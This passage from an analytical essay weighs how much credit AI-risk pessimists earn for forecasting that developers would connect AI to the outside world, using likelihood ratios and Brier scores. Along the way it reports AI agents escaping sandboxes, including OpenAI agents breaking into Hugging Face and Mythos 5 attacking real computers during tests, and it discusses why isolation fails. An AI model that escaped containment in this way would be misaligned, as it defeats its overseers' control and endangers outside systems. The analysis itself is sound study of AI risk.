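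Outside investigators have had limited access. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They therefore examined the missed warnings of May and June in less depth. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It provides for eight weeks of work, with an option to extend, and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

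METR has also asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The companies would also have to count the runs that stayed offline as intended for anyone to calculate how often isolation fails.

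## How much credit the forecast earns

A forecast that comes true can make the forecaster more believable on other subjects. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Pueyo argued in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026) that "doomers" had predicted exactly this kind of escape, so "their other predictions are more likely". These included AI systems copying themselves across the internet and trying to neutralise people.

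Pueyo was writing about an AI's escape from a sandbox, which mainly supports the older claim that sandboxes don't reliably contain AI. But people can reason the same way from the forecast, arguing that because pessimists correctly expected developers to connect capable AI to the outside world, the pessimists are probably right about the danger too. The strength of that inference depends on what everyone else expected.

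### Likelihood ratios

Evidence favours whichever view made it more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains that statisticians call the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data its "likelihood". Dividing one view's likelihood by a rival's gives the likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that multiplying the odds between two views before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

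None of the early texts gave a probability, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in 2015 pessimists thought there was a 95% chance that developers would connect capable AI to the internet, tools and code execution, and moderates put the chance at 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. For an observer who had considered the two views equally plausible, the odds move from 1 to 1 to about 1.06 to 1, which raises confidence in the pessimists from 50% to about 51%.

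Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at only 20%. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.20, or 4.75, so the observer's confidence in the pessimist over the sceptic rises from 50% to about 83%. The event seriously weakens the sceptic's view but gives the observer almost no information about the moderate's.

| Rival view | Chance it gave to connection | Confidence in the pessimist after connection | Confidence if developers had isolated their AI |
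|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 83% | 6% |

The last column shows that the pessimist could lose much more credit than they could gain. In the comparison with the moderate, the pessimist gains about one percentage point because the forecast succeeded, and would have lost seventeen if it had failed. The same imbalance applies to anyone who confidently makes a prediction that others share.

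If an observer compares all three views at once, starting with equal confidence in each, the pessimist's view ends with about 46%, the moderate's with 44% and the sceptic's with 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here, the moderate's view gains almost as much from the drop in confidence in the sceptic's view as the pessimist's does.

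How much credit the pessimists deserve therefore depends on whether anyone held the 20% view. Christiano, a moderate, also expected that developers would not keep advanced AI isolated, so the forecast gives little reason to prefer a pessimist to him. The sceptics whom Yudkowsky and Soares remember may have held the 20% view, but nobody has identified them. LeCun's prediction was only about testing extremely powerful systems.

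Later connected products add much less support for the forecast, because a sceptic who had seen Microsoft connect Bing's chatbot would have expected other companies to follow. The ratios for those releases should be close to 1. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the ratio of 4.75 to each of three releases, which would give a combined ratio of about 107 and raise the observer's confidence in the pessimist over the sceptic from 50% to 99%.

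### A forecast about companies

One objection to giving the pessimists wider credit is that their correct forecast was about how companies behave, while their central claim is that alignment is very hard. Competition and customer demand would push companies to connect their systems whether alignment were hard or easy. Gwern's argument about bottlenecks, for example, applies equally to an AI with perfectly good aims.

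If developers are equally likely to connect advanced AI to the outside world whether alignment is hard or easy, the likelihood ratio of hard to easy alignment is 1, and the forecast's success is no evidence about alignment. The ratio might even be slightly below 1, because companies would have less reason to hesitate if alignment were easy, and so would be a little more likely to connect their systems.

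The forecast can still affect estimates of the overall risk, because many reassuring arguments relied on isolation as a safeguard. Suppose someone in 2015 saw a 20% chance that a developer would build a capable AI with dangerous aims, but expected isolation to prevent a catastrophe in three out of four such cases. That person would have put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. If they then learn that developers won't isolate their systems, they should raise the estimate to 20% unless another safeguard replaces isolation, even though the difficulty of alignment hasn't changed.

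The size of this effect depends on how much someone had expected isolation to help. A person who had the same 20% worry but expected isolation to help in only one case out of ten would start at 18% and also end at 20%. Christiano's position was closer to this, since he thought an AI dangerous enough to need isolation would probably be dangerous offline too. Millidge's was closer to the first example until he concluded from Bing that nobody would use isolation.

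The reply is also awkward for many pessimists. Yudkowsky argued for two decades that isolation could not contain a sufficiently capable AI. If he was right, developers gave up little protection against such a system when they abandoned isolation, and their decision should hardly have changed his estimate of the risk. Pessimists can still say that isolation would have protected people from weaker systems or given researchers more time, but then they have to give it more credit than they did in their best-known texts.

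The reply gives people who had counted on isolation a sound reason to worry more, but not a reason to adopt the pessimists' view of alignment. For that they need evidence about how AI systems behave, such as Mythos 5's attacks on real computers during Anthropic's tests. Pueyo's inference from the July incident is somewhat better than the inference from the forecast, because the incident involved the agents' choices as well as OpenAI's.

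Even so, Pueyo wrote that his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone had probably fallen that week, because people finally seemed to be reacting. He also thought AI was improving itself over months or years instead of hours, that shortages of computing power and electricity would slow it down, and that training on human language had given it some grasp of human values. His reasons are open to dispute, but they concern the questions that pessimists and moderates disagree about, which the forecast doesn't resolve.

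### Harmless systems in 2023

Another objection is that the forecast first came true before developers' caution had been seriously tested. Few people thought that Bing's chatbot or GPT-4 with a browser could cause a catastrophe, so even a careful company would have connected them to the internet.

If, for illustration, a careful company had a 98% chance of connecting such a product and a reckless company had a 99% chance, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.01. An observer would then learn almost nothing from the launch of ChatGPT plugins about whether OpenAI is careful or reckless.

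The reply is that early decisions shape later ones. Once millions of people use a connected product, the company has revenue to protect, customers who expect certain features and staff used to working in a certain way. Hilton considered a version of this argument in 2022 and was not persuaded.

For products, later events support the reply. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but released it with largely the same network settings it had chosen for a less capable agent eight months earlier. It also offered Astra through ChatGPT and Codex, which it had built around connected agents. A company designing its first product around a model as dangerous as Astra might have chosen differently.

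The habits were weaker inside the laboratories, where OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened isolation after the break-ins of 2026.

Dangerous models are also a better test of how careful a company is. Suppose a careful company would have a 40% chance of releasing a model like Astra with its connections open, because it might trust its other safeguards, and a reckless company would have a 95% chance. Such a release would now be about 2.4 times as likely from a reckless company, so seeing one would raise an observer's confidence that the company is reckless from 50% to about 70%. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that it is careful, since a reckless company would have been less likely to shelve the model. The objection rules out large conclusions from 2023 alone, but it is weaker against the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

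### Whether pessimists helped to bring it about

Some critics think that pessimists made their own forecast come true by persuading people that boxing AI was futile. *Is law (AI lawyer) safety critical?*, a page of comments by the LessWrong user Lone Pine, includes a short mock history of the debate, written in 2023. In it, Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill everyone. Optimists suggest putting it in a box, and he explains why this won't work. In the 2020s the optimists accept his argument and decide not to bother with boxes, which astonishes the people worried about AI safety.

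Lone Pine agreed with Yudkowsky that boxes would fail, but objected that nobody had campaigned for developers to use them anyway. A strong campaign, Lone Pine argued, might have made OpenAI more reluctant to connect its models, and Bing's chatbot and the ChatGPT plugins might have arrived a year or two later, or never. Lone Pine admitted that nobody can know, but thought it strange to complain that something had not happened "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

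That last claim is too strong. Habryka, Sotala and Yampolskiy, and Babcock and his colleagues all argued for some form of boxing. But the best-known pessimist spent much more effort showing that boxes would fail than asking developers to build them.

There is some evidence that this discouraged people. Another LessWrong user recalled proposing that researchers train an AI on data without information about humans or computers, then study it in a sandbox. People worried about AI safety replied that the plan was not very useful because it would not work for the most extreme levels of intelligence. The user reported that a few months later they had begun to think it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

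At OpenAI, Hilton defended WebGPT partly with a similar argument, that only severe restrictions would help much. He may have reached this view without Yudkowsky's influence, but it shows how a belief that weak isolation is useless can become a reason to remove it.

The usual reply is that commercial motives would have been enough to get AI connected to outside tools. OpenAI's users were asking for plugins, and independent programmers were building their own connected systems, such as AutoGPT. None of them needed to believe that boxing was futile. A campaign for boxing might have delayed some releases at the most safety-conscious companies, but to prevent connection altogether, it would also have had to persuade Microsoft and many independent programmers.

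A commenter on Matthews (2026), *The AI people have been right a lot*, raised a wider version of the objection, that early work on AI safety may have started the race between developers sooner and sped it up. It may have done so by getting future leaders of AI companies interested in the technology, introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and helping OpenAI to get started. The commenter had not investigated this history and called it only a plausible criticism. If the criticism is right, people who feared advanced AI helped to create the commercial competition that the usual reply relies on.

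Influence of this kind would make the forecast's success weaker evidence about companies, even though the forecast could still be true, because an observer could no longer attribute all of their behaviour to ordinary incentives. This correction is probably small for everyday products, because the commercial evidence is strong. It could be larger for the timing of the first releases, which a few people at a few companies decided.

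### No date and no probability

The forecast is also easy to remember because it came true. It had no deadline, so it could never have been clearly wrong. If every chatbot had still been offline in 2026, the forecast could still have come true later. It therefore deserves less credit than a forecast that could have failed on a known date.

Choosing a successful prediction after the event creates a further problem, because anyone who searches through enough hypotheses after seeing the data can find one that fits well, even if it is false. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), an essay on the philosophy of statistics, uses this to criticise the rule that data support whichever hypothesis made them more probable.

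Suppose a forecaster with no special insight makes ten independent predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A much better forecaster, whose predictions each have a 60% chance, will almost certainly have at least one success. If an admirer reports only that success, the report favors the better forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. The total number of successes would be far more informative, because the first forecaster should expect three and the second six.

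The forecast can be partly defended against this criticism. Sotala published his reasons in 2015, 2016 and 2018, before any company had sold a chatbot with web search, and the reasons he stressed, money and competition, seem to be the ones that mattered. A lucky guess would be less likely to get the reasons right too. But his list also included sympathy for the AI, desperation and crime, none of which explains the main releases. The best way to judge how much luck was involved is to look at what he got wrong as well as what he got right.

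### Other forecasts by the same people

The best-known attempt to count failed predictions is the researcher Ben Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). It argues that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other intelligent people who have spent a long time on the subject.

Garfinkel began with two failed predictions by Yudkowsky. By 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build, between 2005 and 2020 and probably around 2008 or 2010, an AI that would surpass human abilities.

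His third example was a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team working in a basement until a few insights let them write an AI that could reprogram itself and rapidly become far more powerful than anything else in the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thought the following decade fitted Hanson's view better, because progress had required enormous amounts of computing power and data. He also noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

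This example matters for boxing because a secretive team in a basement has few customers, while the companies that connected their models were large, well known and eager to sell to the public. Yudkowsky's 2008 picture gave little reason to think about product launches, which may help explain why he wrote much more about AI escaping than about developers releasing it.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had formed the impression that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and had then chosen the examples that came to mind. He admitted that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. His list, like a list of successes, therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate.

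The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied under Garfinkel's post that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that those with cleaner records had often made no large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still take the general direction of his views seriously. Garfinkel answered that being first to take an idea seriously does not make someone's later predictions about it reliable, and that a person may be early because they are overconfident.

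Both points can be right, because they concern different uses of a record. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to examine the problems he raises, but it gives little reason to accept his estimate of the risk, which is where he differs from the moderates. Garfinkel himself took AI risk seriously, yet he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

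Critics also cite an essay from 17 November 2008 in which Yudkowsky appeared to dismiss neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. He wrote that they had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years and mocked people who still presented them as a revolutionary idea. According to a summary quoted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, the essay's main point was that neural networks and logic-based AI are just two designs among many.

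Yudkowsky added in the same essay that the 30 years of failure did not by themselves justify any particular conclusion, and he praised the main method of training neural networks for working well on many problems. His defenders say that he was attacking the marketing, that his chief worry was how hard it would be to make such opaque systems safe, and that his real mistake was about timing. Others reply that the essay doesn't read as if he expected neural networks to succeed. The essay is hard to score because it makes no definite prediction, so counting it as a clear miss is as questionable as counting a vague remark about isolating AI as a clear hit.

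In August 2026, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, a participant in the early debates published reviews by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of four texts written before 2015. The texts were a chapter by Yudkowsky, a paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI might develop, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2013 conversation that included Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The person who commissioned the reviews summarized the verdict on Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book as mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. In its review of the conversation, Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

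These verdicts are plausible but weak evidence. The person who commissioned the reviews had not vetted them beyond telling Claude to check its own findings. Claude knew how events had turned out, which makes it easy to read foresight into an old passage. It was also judging a conversation involving the head of the company that made it. The four texts were chosen after a dramatic incident, so they are not a fair sample of what people worried about AI had predicted.

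Matthews, a former journalist, makes a better case for some trust. In a 2015 Vox article, he complained that worries about AI were distracting effective altruists from helping the poor. He now says he was wrong and that he trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more". He points to the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who made predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their predictions proved very accurate, except that AI companies earned much more than they expected.

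Those predictions had a deadline and, for revenue, a number, so they could be publicly proven wrong. The group Matthews credits is also much broader than the pessimists, and includes people who disagreed about how dangerous AI would be but expected it to matter a great deal. His argument is a good reason to listen to that whole group, though he is still extremely sceptical of predictions of 30% annual economic growth. The argument doesn't help much in choosing between the group's pessimists and its moderates.

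The people whose records are under review also don't match the people who made the forecast. Sotala stated it most fully, so Yudkowsky's failed predictions about nanotechnology don't reduce Sotala's credit for it. Yudkowsky, in turn, gets little credit for Sotala's success, except to the extent that they reasoned in the same way.

### A wording that could have been scored

A forecaster in 2015 could have made the prediction testable without knowing when capable AI would arrive. The time limit could have started when a developer announced a system above a stated level of ability. That threshold would also have excluded the many narrow programs already online.

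The forecast for everyday products might have read: "There is an 80% chance that, within two years of announcing a program that outscores the average university applicant in exams on most school subjects, its developer will let the public use it to fetch live web pages and run code it has written." The two years would plausibly have begun with GPT-4's announcement in March 2023, and OpenAI would have fulfilled the forecast well before the deadline. If OpenAI had kept the model offline until March 2025, the forecast would have failed.

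A stated probability can also be scored numerically. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% would have scored 0.01, one who said 80% would have scored 0.04, and one who said 20% would have scored 0.64. Recording rivals' probabilities at the time would have mattered as much as recording the pessimists', because calculating the likelihood ratio requires both.

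The other versions of the forecast need their own wording.

| Version | Possible wording in 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | By the end of 2026, developers will have given outside customers live internet access through more than half of the models they have declared dangerous | Probably true, though it is unclear what Claude Mythos Preview could reach |
| Test environments, any failure | By the end of 2026, a leading developer will confirm that a model it meant to test offline got online through a setup error | True, from Anthropic's tests with Irregular |
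| Test environments, failure rate | In 2026, more than 1% of the test runs that leading developers mean to keep offline will have a route to the internet | Unknown |

A single mistake among millions of test runs would satisfy the second wording in the table, so even a very careful industry could have made it come true. The wording with a failure rate would be a much better test of how well developers keep their systems isolated. To make that wording scorable, a forecaster in 2015 would also have had to name an auditor with access to the companies' records.
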